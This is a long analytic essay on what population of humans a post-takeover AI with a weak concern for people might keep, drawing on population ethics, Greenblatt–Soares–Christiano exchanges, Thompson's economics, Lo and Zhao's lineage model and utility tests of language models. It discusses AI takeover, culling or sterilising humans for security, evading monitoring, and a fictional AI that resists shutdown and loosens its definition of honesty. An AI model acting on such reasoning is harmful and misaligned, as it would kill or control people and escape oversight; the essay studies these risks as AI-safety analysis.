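An AI that wants the average person to be well off doesn't value the number of people in itself, but the average usually depends on that number. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on economic growth and existential risk, is right about the AI's values when it says that an AI that maximises average utility "does not care for the number of people". The AI still has to end up with some population size, though, and the best size can be a single person or hundreds of billions, depending on how the AI takes its average.

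### Fewer people, more for each

Suppose the AI divides a fixed budget h equally among N people, so that each person gets h/N. If more resources always make a life better, average well-being rises whenever N falls. Greaves concludes that, for a fixed stock of resources, the best population is one person.

The example about total welfare used the curve w = ln(c/c₀), with c₀ at 500 watts, and a budget of a billionth of the Sun's output. The same curve and budget show how much the two concerns differ.

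| Number of people | Power for each | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 280 trillion | 1,360 watts | 1 |
| 8 billion | 48 million watts | 11.5 |
| 10,000 | 38 trillion watts | 25 |
| 1 | 380 quadrillion watts | 34 |

An AI that cared about total welfare would choose the top row, and one that cared about the average would choose the bottom row. Every halving of the population adds 0.69 to the average, so the second AI would always prefer fewer people.

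In an ordinary economy, people also make each other better off. Greaves expects average welfare to follow an inverted U as the population grows. A very small society spends all its time finding food and can't support doctors, printers or teachers, while a very large one suffers from crowding and shortages. Almost all the early economists who wrote about the "optimum population" meant the peak of this curve. But people living on an AI's allotment wouldn't need each other's work, so most of the initial rise in average welfare would disappear.

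People might still need each other's company. Suppose that each doubling of the population raises everyone's welfare by 1, up to a population of 1,000. Doubling the population also halves each person's resources, but this lowers welfare by only 0.69, so the AI adds people until there are 1,000. The budget doesn't affect this number, and a larger budget would only make the same 1,000 people better off. If the company gained from each doubling raised welfare by only 0.5, the best population would be one person again.

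The AI might also provide the companionship. *The Sum of Averages* (Grill 2023), which defends a version of the average view, considers a future in which only one person is alive at a time. She lives happily among artificial companions that are not persons, and clones herself on her deathbed. Grill thinks people drawn to averaging could accept this future. If it still seems worse than it could be, that may be because her life isn't as good as a life can be.

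A concern for average welfare can favour a small population even without scarcity. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagined a history in which only Eve and Adam ever live, and their lives are wonderful. On the average view, it would be worse if a billion billion other people lived instead, with lives almost as good. Parfit found this hard to believe but not absurd. The average view also implies that it would be worse if these people lived in addition to Eve and Adam, who would be just as happy either way, and Parfit called this absurd.

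In Sider's version of the case, Adam and Eve each have a welfare of 100 and can create 100 people with a welfare of 99. The new people would take nothing from anyone, but the average would fall from 100 to about 99.02, so the average view implies that Adam and Eve shouldn't create them. An AI with this concern might therefore refuse to let people have children who would be one percent less happy than their parents, even if it had resources to spare.

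### A best possible life

The AI refuses to add people only if they would be worse off than everyone else. If it can make them exactly as well off, the average stays the same, and the AI doesn't care how many people there are.

This could happen if welfare saturates, meaning that beyond some point more resources don't improve a life. Suppose 10 kilowatts is enough for the best life a human can have. An AI that devotes 800 gigawatts to humans, which is what the bodies of 8 billion people use, can give that life to 80 million people. It could also give it to 8 million people, or to only 80 people, and the average would be the same. With more than 80 million people, someone gets less than 10 kilowatts and the average drops. The concern therefore caps the population at the total power available divided by the power needed for a best life, but it gives no reason to prefer one population size over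 another up to that cap.

With 800 gigawatts available, the cap would be 80 million people, one percent of the present population, and the AI would have a reason to get rid of the other 99 percent, or at least to let their numbers fall. With a billionth of the Sun's output, the cap would be 38 trillion, and the population could grow nearly 5,000-fold before reaching it. So the same AI could endanger almost everyone in the first years after a takeover and stop being a danger once it had more energy, though people might not survive that long.

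Welfare might level off but never stop rising. Take w = 10(1 − e^(−c/2000)), with c in watts. At 10 kilowatts welfare is 9.93, and at 20 kilowatts it is 9.9995. Cutting the population from 80 million to 40 million raises the average by 0.07, and cutting it again to 20 million raises it by less than a thousandth. The best population is still one person, but the gain from each further cut becomes so small that almost any other preference would outweigh it, including a very faint reluctance to kill.

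The AI's indifference also depends on having a fixed share set aside for humans. With a fixed exchange rate, an extra person under saturation adds nothing to the average but takes 10 kilowatts from the AI's other aims, so the AI keeps as few people as it can. The logarithmic curve gives the same answer. Let A be the strength of the concern and p the value to the AI of a unit of resources. The AI chooses c to maximise A ln(c/c₀) − pNc, which gives c = A/(pN). The total it gives them, Nc, is then A/p whatever the number of people, so each person gets more when there are fewer of them.

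It also matters whether the AI cares about how good people's lives are at each moment or about how much good each life contains from beginning to end. Hurka (1982), in *Average Utilitarianisms*, found six theories called average utilitarianism, which differ mainly in this respect. One adds up the happiness in each life and then averages across lives, while another averages happiness across the people alive at each moment and then adds up those averages.

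Under the first of these, saturation doesn't make the AI indifferent, because a longer life contains more happiness. The store of energy from the earlier example, enough to keep 8 billion people alive for about 160 trillion years, could keep half as many alive for twice as long, and each life would contain twice as much welfare. The AI would therefore again prefer fewer people, down to a single person. It would also have no reason to provide luxury. On the logarithmic curve, a watt produces the most welfare at 1,360 watts per person, so an AI that wanted the best possible average life would keep one person in modest conditions for an extremely long time. Hurka noticed a version of this problem, in which a life that is barely worth living at any moment counts as better than a shorter, wonderful one if it lasts long enough.

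### Raising the average by removing people

So far we have assumed that everyone is equally well off. If some people are better off than others, the AI can raise the average without improving anyone's life, by getting rid of those who are worse off than average.

Hurka imagines a world where nearly everyone enjoys 1,000 units of happiness a year, on a scale where the best lives today reach 10. One person enjoys only 900. If the AI averages across the people alive at each moment, this person, though extremely happy, lowers the average every year, and the AI does better by killing them. Parfit argued that versions of the view that count only people alive after we have acted also imply that it would be better to kill "all but the most ecstatic". Killing everyone below the average raises the average, which puts some of the survivors below it, and this can go on until only the happiest person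 is left.

Counting whole lives mostly prevents this. Suppose ten people each live for 80 years. Nine have a welfare of 10 a year and the tenth has 9.

| | Average at a moment | Average over whole lives |
|---|---|---|
| The tenth person lives to 80 | 9.9 | 792 |
| The AI kills the tenth person at 40 | 10 | 756 |

Killing the tenth person raises the average at every later moment, but that person still counts among those who have lived. Their life is now shorter and worse, which lowers the average over whole lives. The exception is someone whose remaining years would be bad on balance. An AI that averaged over whole lives would end such a life early, though the person might agree.

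This protection can be lost, however, if a person's lifetime welfare is counted in every year they are alive, an approach Grill considers. Suppose one person lives to 80 and has a lifetime welfare of 90, while another would have 50 by living to 80 or 48 by dying at 70. Added up over the 80 years, the yearly averages come to 5,600 if the second person lives to 80 and 5,730 if that person dies at 70. The total is higher with the early death, even though it makes that person's life worse, because a below-average life counts in ten fewer years. Grill avoids this result by counting each life once, in the year it begins.

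Another of Hurka's theories averages the quality of the moments within each life, then averages the results across lives. Someone who has enjoyed 1,000 units every year and can expect 900 a year from now on would lower their own average by living longer, so under this theory we ought to kill them. An AI with this preference might end every life at its peak. It's hard to imagine a developer wanting that, but the phrase "the average quality of people's lives" fits this theory about as well as it fits the others.

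An AI that counts whole lives can still raise the average by choosing which people come to exist. Parfit imagines a disease that makes nearly everyone in the world sterile, while French scientists produce just enough antidote for France. The French already had the best lives, but for centuries they are slightly worse off than they would have been because they get no new art or technology from abroad. The people elsewhere who can't have children suffer too. The average across present and future lives still rises, because billions of people whose lives would have been good, but slightly less good than French lives, are never born.

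An AI could produce this outcome deliberately. It would kill nobody and would let everyone now alive live out the best life it could give them, but it would restrict parenthood to people whose children it expected to be the happiest. If it could reliably identify a happier group within that group, it would repeat the selection in the next generation. The population would keep shrinking until the AI could no longer tell whose children would be happiest, or until the lack of company began to make people less happy.

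### Counting the dead

An AI that wants the average human life to go well might count every human who has ever lived. This changes the result, because most of those people are dead and the AI can't improve their lives. It can only offset their effect on the average by adding people whose lives go better.

Let P be the number of people already counted and μ their average welfare. If the AI adds N people with welfare w, the new average is

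μ + (w − μ) × N/(P + N).

Suppose 117 billion people have lived so far with an average welfare of 2, and the AI can give each new person a welfare of 10. Adding 8 billion people brings the average to 2.5. Adding a trillion brings it to 9.2. Each additional person brings the average closer to 10, but it never reaches 10, so an AI that gave up nothing by supporting them would want the population to keep growing forever.

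The figure of 117 billion comes from the Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* It covers all births since about 190,000 BCE, including the 8 billion people now alive, so about 109 billion have died. For more than 99 percent of that time, nobody kept records. Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* starts 50,000 years ago and gets just over 93 billion with one method and more than 140 billion with a simpler one. The uncertainty hardly matters here, because a trillion new people would bring the average to between 9.0 and 9.3 with any of these figures.

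The average welfare of 2 is invented, but a low figure is plausible if the AI counts whole lives. PRB estimates that life expectancy at birth was only about 10 years for most of human history, and that nearly half of all births took place before the year 1.

If the AI has to give something up for each person, it stops adding people at some point. Suppose it trades increases in the average against what it gives up at a fixed rate. The value of one more person then falls as the average rises, in proportion to 1/(P + N)². If the first new person is worth 1,000 times what the AI gives up for them, the best number of new people, N, is P(√1000 − 1), or about 3.6 trillion. This is a total number of lives, so the AI could spread them over many generations.

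With a fixed budget, the AI also has to decide between more people and better lives. Suppose it uses a billionth of the Sun's output to support a single generation, with welfare again following the logarithmic curve. The best N is where w − μ = 1 + N/P. The answer depends heavily on who is already in the average. (The figures for animals come from Tarsney and Thomas.)

| Whom the AI has already counted | Their number and average welfare | Best number of new people | Welfare of each |
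|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | 1 | 34 |
| All humans so far | 117 billion at 2 | 505 billion | 7.3 |
| Past mammals, weighted by brain and lifespan | 10 trillion at 0 | 24 trillion | 3.4 |
| Past mammals, counted equally | 660 quadrillion at 0 | 280 trillion | 1.0 |

The AI in the bottom row cares only about average welfare, yet it makes the same choice as the AI that cared about total welfare. Tarsney and Thomas's result about large background populations covers the average view as well as variable-value theories. When P is much larger than N, the average is very nearly μ + (w − μ) × N/P. The AI can't change μ or P, so it does best by maximising N × (w − μ), as a critical-level view with its level at μ would recommend. If μ is zero, this equals total welfare.

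Tarsney and Thomas's estimate of 660 quadrillion mammals is deliberately low. It assumes 100 billion wild mammals at any one time, with a tenth of them dying each year, over the 66 million years since the dinosaurs died out. They guess that the animals' average welfare was close to zero, and possibly below it, because most died young. If it was below zero, an AI that included these animals would raise the average by adding humans whose lives were slightly worse than nothing. In Parfit's Hell Three, a similar case involving people, nearly everyone's life is terrible, and tyrants promise to make any new children suffer a little less than their parents. On the average view, people ought to have the children.

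An AI concerned about *human* welfare would presumably leave mammals out, so the row with 505 billion people seems more relevant. But that row depends on the AI's view of history. Hurka imagines that past lives contained 100,000 units of happiness on average and that lives from now on will contain only 90,000, because winter has disappeared. An AI averaging over everyone who ever lived would then want people to stop having children and let humanity die out.

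This is a sharper version of the objection about the ancient Egyptians, which Parfit made before Hudson did. Parfit argued that research in Egyptology can't be relevant to whether people should have children, but it would be relevant for an AI with this concern. New evidence about life in the Stone Age could change the number of people the AI wanted by billions.

Grill's version of the view is designed to prevent this. It averages the lifetime welfare of people born in the same year, then adds up the yearly averages. The ancient Egyptians are counted in earlier averages, so they don't affect the value of a child born today. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, a reply to Grill, gives a reason to doubt that this goes far enough. A woman in ancient Mesoamerica had no more reason than we do to consider the welfare of Egyptians before having a child, but Grill's version would average her child's welfare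 with that of Egyptians born in the same year.

An AI could also ignore the past and average only over people it can still affect. Its preferences would then change as time passed. Tarsney and Thomas describe two decisions. The first is whether to create a person with welfare 0, who will be gone before the second decision, or a person with welfare −1, who will still be alive after it. The second is whether to create three people with welfare 5 or one with welfare 6. If the first person is gone, the second decision-maker averages only over the newcomers and so creates the one person with welfare 6. If the person with welfare −1 is still alive, creating three people raises the average more, so the decision-maker does that instead. A first decision-maker who foresees these choices prefers to create the person with welfare −1, because the average across everyone created is then 3.5 rather than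 3.

Tarsney and Thomas consider two separate agents, but a single AI could conflict with its later self in the same way. It might create someone with negative welfare to stop its later self from choosing a smaller population. Both selves would have preferred the person with welfare 0 followed by the three with 5, but neither could bring it about alone.

### When nobody is left

With no humans, average welfare is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Tarsney and Thomas leave empty worlds out of their analysis because average utilitarianism doesn't evaluate them. An AI could bring about an empty world, so it can't ignore them. What it does depends on how its preference treats an undefined average.

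If the AI treats average welfare in an empty world as zero, it would consider extinction bad when people's average welfare is positive and good when it is negative. With a fixed budget, it would keep at least one happy person. With a fixed exchange rate, it would keep that person only if it valued a high average more than what it had to give up, which might not be the case if its concern were weak.

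If the AI doesn't rank worlds without humans, its concern gives it no reason to avoid human extinction. It may want any humans who exist to be well off, much as someone can want their guests to be comfortable without wanting guests. Such an AI would let the last person die if that helped its other aims even slightly.

If an AI counts the dead, the average is still defined after extinction. It stays where it was, at 2 in the earlier example, and extinction is a loss only because the AI could have raised the average. The size of the loss depends on how many beings are already counted. Tarsney and Thomas consider 10 billion living people with a welfare of 1 and a possible future population of 10¹⁷ with a welfare of 2. They ask how much welfare the living should give up to reduce the chance of a catastrophe that would prevent that future. Adding 10 trillion past beings with an average welfare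 of zero makes the acceptable sacrifice 2,000 times larger than when no past beings are counted. Adding 10²⁰ makes it 10 million times larger. When no past beings are counted, a high average among the living is nearly as good as a high average among 10¹⁷ people, so the AI has little reason to care whether the larger population exists.

Grill's version opposes extinction more directly. Each year's average adds to the total, and a long enough stretch without births adds nothing, so the AI wants humanity to last. It has no reason to want many people in any one year, and if its store of energy is finite, it has a reason to want few, because a smaller population can last longer. Grill suggests that anyone who objects to this could separately value the number of people, for example by assigning some value to each of the first million births in a period.

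An AI might have both an average-welfare concern and an existence concern. The existence concern would rule out extinction and set a minimum population, such as the 40,000 people in four colonies. The average-welfare concern would then oppose going above that minimum, as long as extra resources still improved people's lives. An existence concern alone produces a cap only if the AI wants the resources for something else. With both concerns, the AI could reserve a billionth of the Sun's output for humans, have no other use for that energy, and still stop at 40,000 people, because a larger population would leave each person with less than 9.5 trillion watts.

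## How the AI's other aims and its idea of a human change the number

The AI in the preceding sections had one clear preference about humans and acted alone. A real one would probably have many other preferences, an odd idea of what counts as a human, and perhaps rivals. Any of these can change the number of people more than replacing one form of concern with another would.

### Edited humans

Soares and Yudkowsky's main objection to leftover concern is that an AI's other preferences would reshape that concern. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suppose for the sake of argument that an AI picks up millions or billions of preferences from its surroundings, including one for "free people getting what they want", and spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe's resources on that one. They doubt that AIs would collect preferences this way, which seems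 to them like a human quirk. Even if one did, they think the phrase could be interpreted in many ways, and they list seven things the AI might do. The right-hand column adds the likely effect on human numbers, which they don't discuss.

| What the AI does | What happens to human numbers |
|---|---|
| Grants any wish within a small budget, with no safeguards | They fall to zero once somebody wishes for the end of humanity |
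| Keeps people apart so they can't kill each other, and gives each a limited supply of wishes | They start at 8 billion at most, with few births, and most people ruin their minds or lives |
| Builds a small habitable world and satisfies every apparent preference, including spite | The size of the world limits them, as does the harm people wish on each other |
| Governs humanity by the values of the 2020s, however much people outgrow them | They depend on what those values imply about births |
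| Lets humanity change, but steers the change towards its own tastes | They follow the AI's tastes, and the result may not be human |
| Counts all life forms nearly equally as people | They are small, because nematodes, the most numerous animals, get most of the budget |
| Digitises everyone's brain, puts the minds in a simulation and leaves them alone | Up to 8 billion uploads exist, until one of them becomes a permanent dictator and decides for the rest |

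Soares and Yudkowsky offer these as examples rather than predictions, and expect reality to be stranger. The nematode example shows how much a definition can change the number. Suppose there are a billion nematodes for each human, and a billionth of the Sun's output is divided equally among all of these creatures. Humans would then get about 380 megawatts in total, enough for 250,000 people at today's average energy use.

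Competing preferences could also change the people themselves. Let x measure how much the AI alters a person, from 0 for no change to 1 for a creature with nothing human left. Suppose the AI's concern values each creature at u(1 − x²), and its other tastes value the alteration at gx. The AI then does best with

x = g/(2u),

or with x = 1 if g is more than twice u. If g is a tenth of u, the AI changes people by 5 percent. A weak concern has a small u, so a slight taste for something else can overwhelm it. But that other taste has to be about humans. An AI that otherwise cares only about galaxies has no reason to edit people, except to make them use less.

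The reader who disputed the meaning of "slight caring" with Greenblatt suggested that an AI might have small motivations that do involve humans or their planet, such as optimising Earth for beauty, for obedience to the law, or for giving a personal assistant rewarding work. Greenblatt didn't dismiss this, but pointed out that an AI could do something destructive with Earth and still keep people alive elsewhere using very few resources. Greenblatt estimated about an 8 percent chance that such active motives kill many people and about a 4 percent chance that they cause extinction.

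AI 2027, a fictional scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, illustrates how a preference can persist after the people it was about are gone. Training leaves an AI called Agent-4 with several drives, such as continuing AI research, gaining knowledge and avoiding shutdown. It barely cares what humans want, much as most people barely care what insects want. In the ending where the AI race continues, humanity dies, but the AIs keep human-like creatures they engineered to approve of everything the AIs do. If Agent-4 only wants some approval to exist, one office full of these creatures is enough. If it wants as much approval as possible, it has something like a number concern, but for creatures that are easier to please than people.

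The same scenario suggests how training could distort an AI's concern for humans before any takeover. In it, an AI that is supposed to be honest gradually stops counting convenient wording as dishonest, because a stricter definition of dishonesty interferes with its tasks. Its definition of "human" or "alive" could drift in the same way if the ordinary one were inconvenient.

### People the AI wouldn't replace

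Soares told Greenblatt that an AI with a weak preference about humans could probably satisfy it better with something other than the people who already exist. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares called it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans. But if the AI acted on this by building an optimised facsimile of humanity, Soares would still say it had killed us.

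This objection is strongest against a concern that ranks kinds of creature. It is weaker against a concern for particular people. Parents who love their daughter, for example, don't look for a child who would score higher on the qualities they love in her. Of the four forms, only concern for living people is for particular people. The other three are about humans in general, so the AI can satisfy them with humans it designs itself.

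Greenblatt made a similar point about aliens. Suppose humans kept control of the future and met aliens who wanted to stay on their planet and not have it turned into computing hardware. Greenblatt doubted that humans would do anything to them as bad as killing them. One commenter was less sure and expected humans to upload the aliens anyway, because the same matter could then support vastly more minds.

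Christiano considered the objection that people who thought for long enough would see no reason to favour creatures that merely happen to exist, and would replace them with something better. He doesn't believe that humans would collectively give up 99 percent of their kindness in this way. Another participant in that exchange expected the idea of respecting weak agents' preferences to split into different versions under extreme optimisation, but thought some options would be good under most of those versions. Those options presumably include leaving 8 billion people alive and mostly unaltered, but not filling galaxies with a redesigned species.

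If this protection holds, the population stays near its present size, and the AI has no reason to breed a better one. But it could still alter the people it keeps, just as a parent who would never exchange their daughter for another child may try hard to change her.

### Uploads and simpler minds

An AI that counts uploads as human can support each person with far less power. How much less is unknown, so the following table assumes that an upload needs 1 watt, compared with 100 watts for a living body. The power budget is again a billionth of the Sun's output.

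| Form of concern | Only biological people count | Uploads count |
|---|---|---|
| Existence concern | 40,000 people on 4 megawatts | 40,000 uploads on 40 kilowatts |
| Concern for living people | 8 billion people on 800 gigawatts | 8 billion uploads on 8 gigawatts |
| Number concern | 3.8 quadrillion people | 380 quadrillion uploads |
| Average-welfare concern, if the best life takes 100 times the minimum power | Up to 38 trillion people | Up to 3.8 quadrillion uploads |

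In each row, the AI does at least as well by its own standards with uploads, and it may keep no biological people. With an existence concern, it saves resources and the number stays the same, but with a number concern it uses the saved resources for more minds.

The effect is even larger under a fixed exchange rate. The AI that valued one star as much as a trillion trillion people supported nobody when each person needed 1,500 watts. But a star could support 380 trillion trillion uploads at 1 watt each, so if the same AI counted uploads as people, it would give every star to them. It would do so even if its concern were 300 times weaker.

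An AI that cares about the number of humans need not stop at faithful uploads. It has a reason to find the simplest program that still counts as a person by its own definition, and then to run as many copies as it can. If copies count separately, they could all be the same person. Soares and Yudkowsky describe a similar case, in which an AI with every human value except a love of novelty repeats the same best day for ever.

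The matter that biological humans need gives the AI a further reason to prefer software. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes assumed that a minimally comfortable human needs 100 times their own weight in matter, or about 8 tonnes, and estimated that computing hardware made from that matter could do as much in one second as all existing computers could in about 3 billion years. The commenter thought most AIs would prefer a universe with humans to an otherwise identical one without them. But keeping humans always displaces something else, so the commenter concluded that biological people were very unlikely to survive.

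Greenblatt replied that wanting to avoid uploading people against their will is a fairly natural part of respecting them, and that keeping their bodies alive would take only a little more. But an AI could evade a simple consent rule. One participant imagined people having to choose between a poor life in a shelter and life as an upload with a standard of living a thousand times higher. Most would probably choose to be uploaded. The AI would still count 8 billion people, but almost none would have bodies.

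### What humans might build

The essayist who would preserve a few thousand humans, the way one might preserve sloths, fears that billions of humans could build more AIs with different aims. The essayist also thinks people would never stop plotting to regain control. Rebels would have an advantage on Earth, since machines depend on long supply chains and dozens of elements, while people need little more than clean water, shelter and food. The essayist suggests that the AI ruin Earth's biosphere on purpose.

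If the essayist is right about the danger, an AI would cap the human population whatever form its concern took. An AI with a number concern would stop adding people once the danger from one more person outweighed that person's value. An AI with an existence concern, which would otherwise be indifferent to numbers on an intact Earth, would have a reason to limit them. An AI that refused to kill anyone could still enforce a cap by preventing births.

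The cap would depend on how the danger grows with population. Suppose each group of a million people independently has a 1 percent chance of building a dangerous rival within a century.

| Population | Chance of a rival within a century |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 1 million | 1% |
| 100 million | 63% |
| 4 billion | Practically 100% |
| 8 billion | Practically 100% |

Halving the present population does not make the AI any safer from a rival. The danger does not fall much until the AI has removed more than 99 percent of people, so fear of a rival is a reason for a drastic reduction rather than a modest one.

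But the AI could change what people are able to do. If keeping them away from advanced computers made each million people a million times less likely to build a rival, the chance of a rival from all 8 billion would be 0.008 percent, slightly lower than the chance from 10,000 people with no restrictions. An AI would need to cap the population for security only if limiting the number of people were easier than limiting their technology.

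In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that killing people would be easier than either, because people would try to defeat any monitoring. Christiano replied that the threat is negligible for a very powerful AI. By his estimate, even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to much less than one in a billion. If the AI was already giving humans a billionth of its resources, this security would increase that amount by less than a thousandth.

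Both could be right at different times. Christiano agrees that a weak AI might struggle to keep humans from being a threat without killing them. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes made the same point about an AI only slightly smarter than humanity as a whole, which would have to worry about missiles and sabotage as well as competing AIs. Greenblatt replied by asking whether killing 90 percent of people would improve an AI's odds more than killing 30 percent. On the figures in the table, neither would prevent a rival, though so many deaths would make organised resistance harder.

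The security cap is therefore most likely early on, and may be temporary. Suppose an AI with a number concern lets only 8 million people survive the years when it is insecure, then allows growth of 2 percent a year. The population would return to 8 billion in about 350 years. That AI would regard this as a short interruption, but an AI with a concern for living people would have permanently lost 99.9 percent of what mattered to it.

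### Humans as workers

An AI might keep more people than its concern requires because it wants what they produce. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, considers an AI that gives no weight to human welfare. It wants zinc to make paperclips, and humans own the zinc. If humans can punish theft, the AI trades for it. If the AI is too strong for humans to punish but has rivals that people can flee to, it takes only part of what they make, so that they stay.

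In the third case, nobody can punish the AI or escape from it. It can steal everything, after which people have little reason to produce more, or it can tax them and leave enough to keep them working. Let S be what it gets by stealing everything in the first year, L the little it can steal in each later year, and T what a tax brings in every year. Let δ be the value the AI places on zinc next year compared with the same zinc now. It prefers taxation if

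δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − L).

If S is 100, T is 40 and L is 10, δ has to be at least two-thirds. Thompson expects an AI to be that patient because it has no natural lifespan. Even an AI with only one chance to steal might pay for zinc in advance, since people can threaten to produce no more than they need for themselves.

Thompson's model has no variable for population but is easy to extend to include one. A patient AI would want more workers as long as the tax from one more exceeded k, the amount it gives up to support that person. If the zinc began to run out, or machines took over part of the work, the AI would want fewer workers. It would be managing a workforce, so it would have no use for people too old or ill to work unless looking after them kept the others productive.

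All this depends on people producing something the AI wants, and on the AI giving up less to get it from them than to get it another way. Thompson relies on comparative advantage: even if an AI is better than humans at making zinc, its computing power may be more valuable elsewhere, such as in designing spacecraft. But comparative advantage shows only that two sides that already exist can gain from trade, not that a worker produces more than the land and energy keeping them alive could produce in another use. Supporting a person whose crops grow under lamps takes about 10,000 watts. Once a machine can do that person's work with less power, an indifferent AI gains by building the machine.

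In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, another supplement to their book, Soares and Yudkowsky argue that humans would just slow a superintelligence down. A human and an AI playing chess together now do worse than the AI alone, and doctors who use AI for diagnosis often do worse than the AI by itself. If the AI needed varied opinions, they say, it could design minds more diverse than people and run them on less energy. Chess and diagnosis are narrow tasks, but Thompson's argument holds only if there is always some task at which humans are worth the resources they use.

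Thompson also considers a self-sufficient AI that harms people only as a side effect, and suggests that humans might offer it something in exchange for stopping. It is hard to see what they could give an AI that needs nothing from them.

*But why would the AI kill us?* compares people to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the car was invented. The remaining horses exist because some people like having them around. The human population could follow the same course under an AI with a weak concern for humans. There might be billions of people while their work was valuable, but after that the population would fall to whatever number the AI cared enough to support.

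### Humans someone else pays for

An outside party might also offer the AI something in return for keeping people alive. Greenblatt has in mind both aliens the AI might meet and parties it could never contact. With the latter, each side would act on a prediction of what the other would do in return, which is called acausal trade. Greenblatt thinks even a tiny fraction of such parties would be enough if they devoted a reasonable share of their resources to it, though the AI would also have to care about at least some of these deals. Soares thought Greenblatt seemed too confident, given how specific and narrow this outcome looked.

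If someone does pay, the number of people depends on what the payer cares about. A payer with an existence concern might offer a single sum for keeping humanity going, so the AI would keep as few people as the deal allowed. One who cared about the people alive at the takeover would pay for each survivor, so the AI would gain nothing from births. A payer who wanted as many humans as possible might pay for each person, and the AI would breed more until the price per person fell to k.

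The terms also have to specify when people are alive. An alien buyer might not arrive for billions of years, and until then the AI could store everyone as scans without running any of them. Soares, who considers it plausible that an AI would sell brain scans to aliens, asked what we should say if it sold several copies of the same person, or if the aliens altered people before reviving them. There might be no living humans for a very long time, and then many copies of a few people. One participant thought that a buyer who insisted on living people throughout would probably also insist on a decent standard of living for them.

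Greenblatt attributed about 60 percent of the plausibility of an AI caring slightly about human survival to trade, and 40 percent to the AI's own concern. On that estimate, the size of the human population may well depend on what a trading partner cares about rather than what the AI does. The most likely trading partners may be civilisations that feared a similar fate. They would presumably care about the people who had been alive at the time, which would favour a population of about 8 billion over a small sample or a vast new population.

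### Several AIs at once

Several AIs might divide the available resources peacefully, each with its own idea of what to do about humans. Suppose 100 AIs share the Sun's output equally and each uses a billionth of its share to support people. If 99 of them have an existence concern and keep 40,000 people each, they support about 4 million in total. If the other has a number concern and allows 100 watts per person, it supports 38 trillion, which is nearly every human alive. A mixture of concerns therefore tends to raise the total, unless some of the AIs object to the people that others keep.

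Competition between AIs leaves people worse off. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models what happens to human numbers when families of AI systems, called lineages, compete to reproduce. Each running copy either spends part of its income on doing something useful for humans or spends all of it on making more copies. Lo and Zhao call the first behaviour aligned, whether or not the AI cares about anyone.

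Helping can still be worthwhile, because AIs sometimes fail together. Copies in one lineage share software and hardware, so a single fault can disable them all, and humans may choose to restore the ones that have been useful. A lineage in which some copies help humans is therefore insured against such failures. Let z be the chance of a failure in each AI generation, and d the fraction of its income that a copy gives up by helping. Humans restore a helpful copy with probability s and a selfish one with probability 1 − s. Let v be the AIs' ability to restore themselves, as a fraction of what human restoration provides. If restoration is the only reward humans offer, the share of helpful behaviour that natural selection favours is

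f = z/d − (1 − z) × (1 − s + v)/(2s − 1),

when s is above one half and the result is between 0 and 1.

Human numbers depend on whether f is large enough. Lo and Zhao assume that people would multiply without AI, that helpful AI activity speeds this growth, and that selfish activity slows it. Both effects become stronger as AIs outnumber people. If there is no limit to how strong they can become, humans survive in the long run when

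f > harm/(benefit + harm),

where benefit and harm are the effects of a given amount of helpful and selfish activity. Above this threshold, both populations grow without limit. Below it, the number of humans falls towards zero. (If the effects do have a limit, the threshold is somewhat lower.)

Suppose failures occur in 2 percent of AI generations, helping takes 10 percent of a copy's income, and AIs can restore themselves one-hundredth as well as humans can restore them. If helpful activity does nine times as much good as selfish activity does harm, humans survive only if f, the helpful share of AI activity, exceeds 10 percent. When humans restore the right copies 90 percent of the time, f is about 6.5 percent, so some AI activity would keep benefiting humans indefinitely, but they would still die out. Humans would have to restore the right copies more than about 86 percent of the time to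 get any help at all, and about 92 percent of the time to survive.

The result assumes that the AI population always has the mix of behaviour that natural selection favours, although Lo and Zhao calculate that reaching this mix could take dozens of human generations. It also assumes that AIs can outgrow humans even without human help. If the AIs can't restore themselves at all, the number of humans doesn't fall to zero. As it drops, failures destroy more of the AIs, so the AIs do less harm and the human population can recover. In one simulation, the two populations rose and fell in turn.

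Luck also matters if a larger human population is better at restoring AIs. Growth then makes helping humans more worthwhile, which leads to further growth, and decline reinforces itself in the same way. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, varying only the timing of failures. Humans reached the safe level within ten generations in 52 percent of them.

Lo and Zhao also tried 400,000 random combinations of plausible-looking values, and f exceeded the required level in 2.4 percent of them. When humans also gave AIs a bonus of up to 20 percent of their income in normal times, the share rose to 36 percent. Lo and Zhao warn against reading these percentages as probabilities, because nobody has measured the quantities involved.

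None of these AIs chooses a human population size, and no shortage of land or energy limits population growth in the model. When the AIs can outgrow humans unaided, the human population either grows endlessly or goes extinct, rather than staying small and stable. A fixed population of 40,000 seems to require an AI, or a group of AIs, secure enough to choose a population size.

The model also shows how long concern for humans could last among selfish competitors. If humans restore all AIs equally, a lineage that spends 5 percent of its income on people shrinks to about 8 percent of its former size, relative to a selfish rival, within 50 AI generations, which Lo and Zhao treat as roughly one human generation. By the same arithmetic, a lineage that spends only a billionth would take about 14 million human generations to fall by half. Steady competition would therefore eliminate generous AIs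 quickly but hardly affect stingy ones. In a race for unclaimed territory, however, even a stingy AI may fall too far behind if it takes the time to move people to safety.

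## What tests of current models show about the form of their concern

We can't test the preferences of an AI that doesn't exist yet, but today's language models answer questions about theirs, including some about numbers of human lives. Their answers fit badly with a pure existence concern. But we can't use them to distinguish a concern for living people from a number concern, because the questions are all about rescuing people, not creating them.

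### Forced choices and fitted utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made the best-known measurements in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to a 10 percent fall in global poverty, and required 23 language models to choose which of two outcomes they would prefer. They asked each question repeatedly, with the outcomes in both orders, to estimate the probability that a model would choose one over the other.

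The researchers then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the choices. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The chance that the model prefers x to y is

P = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

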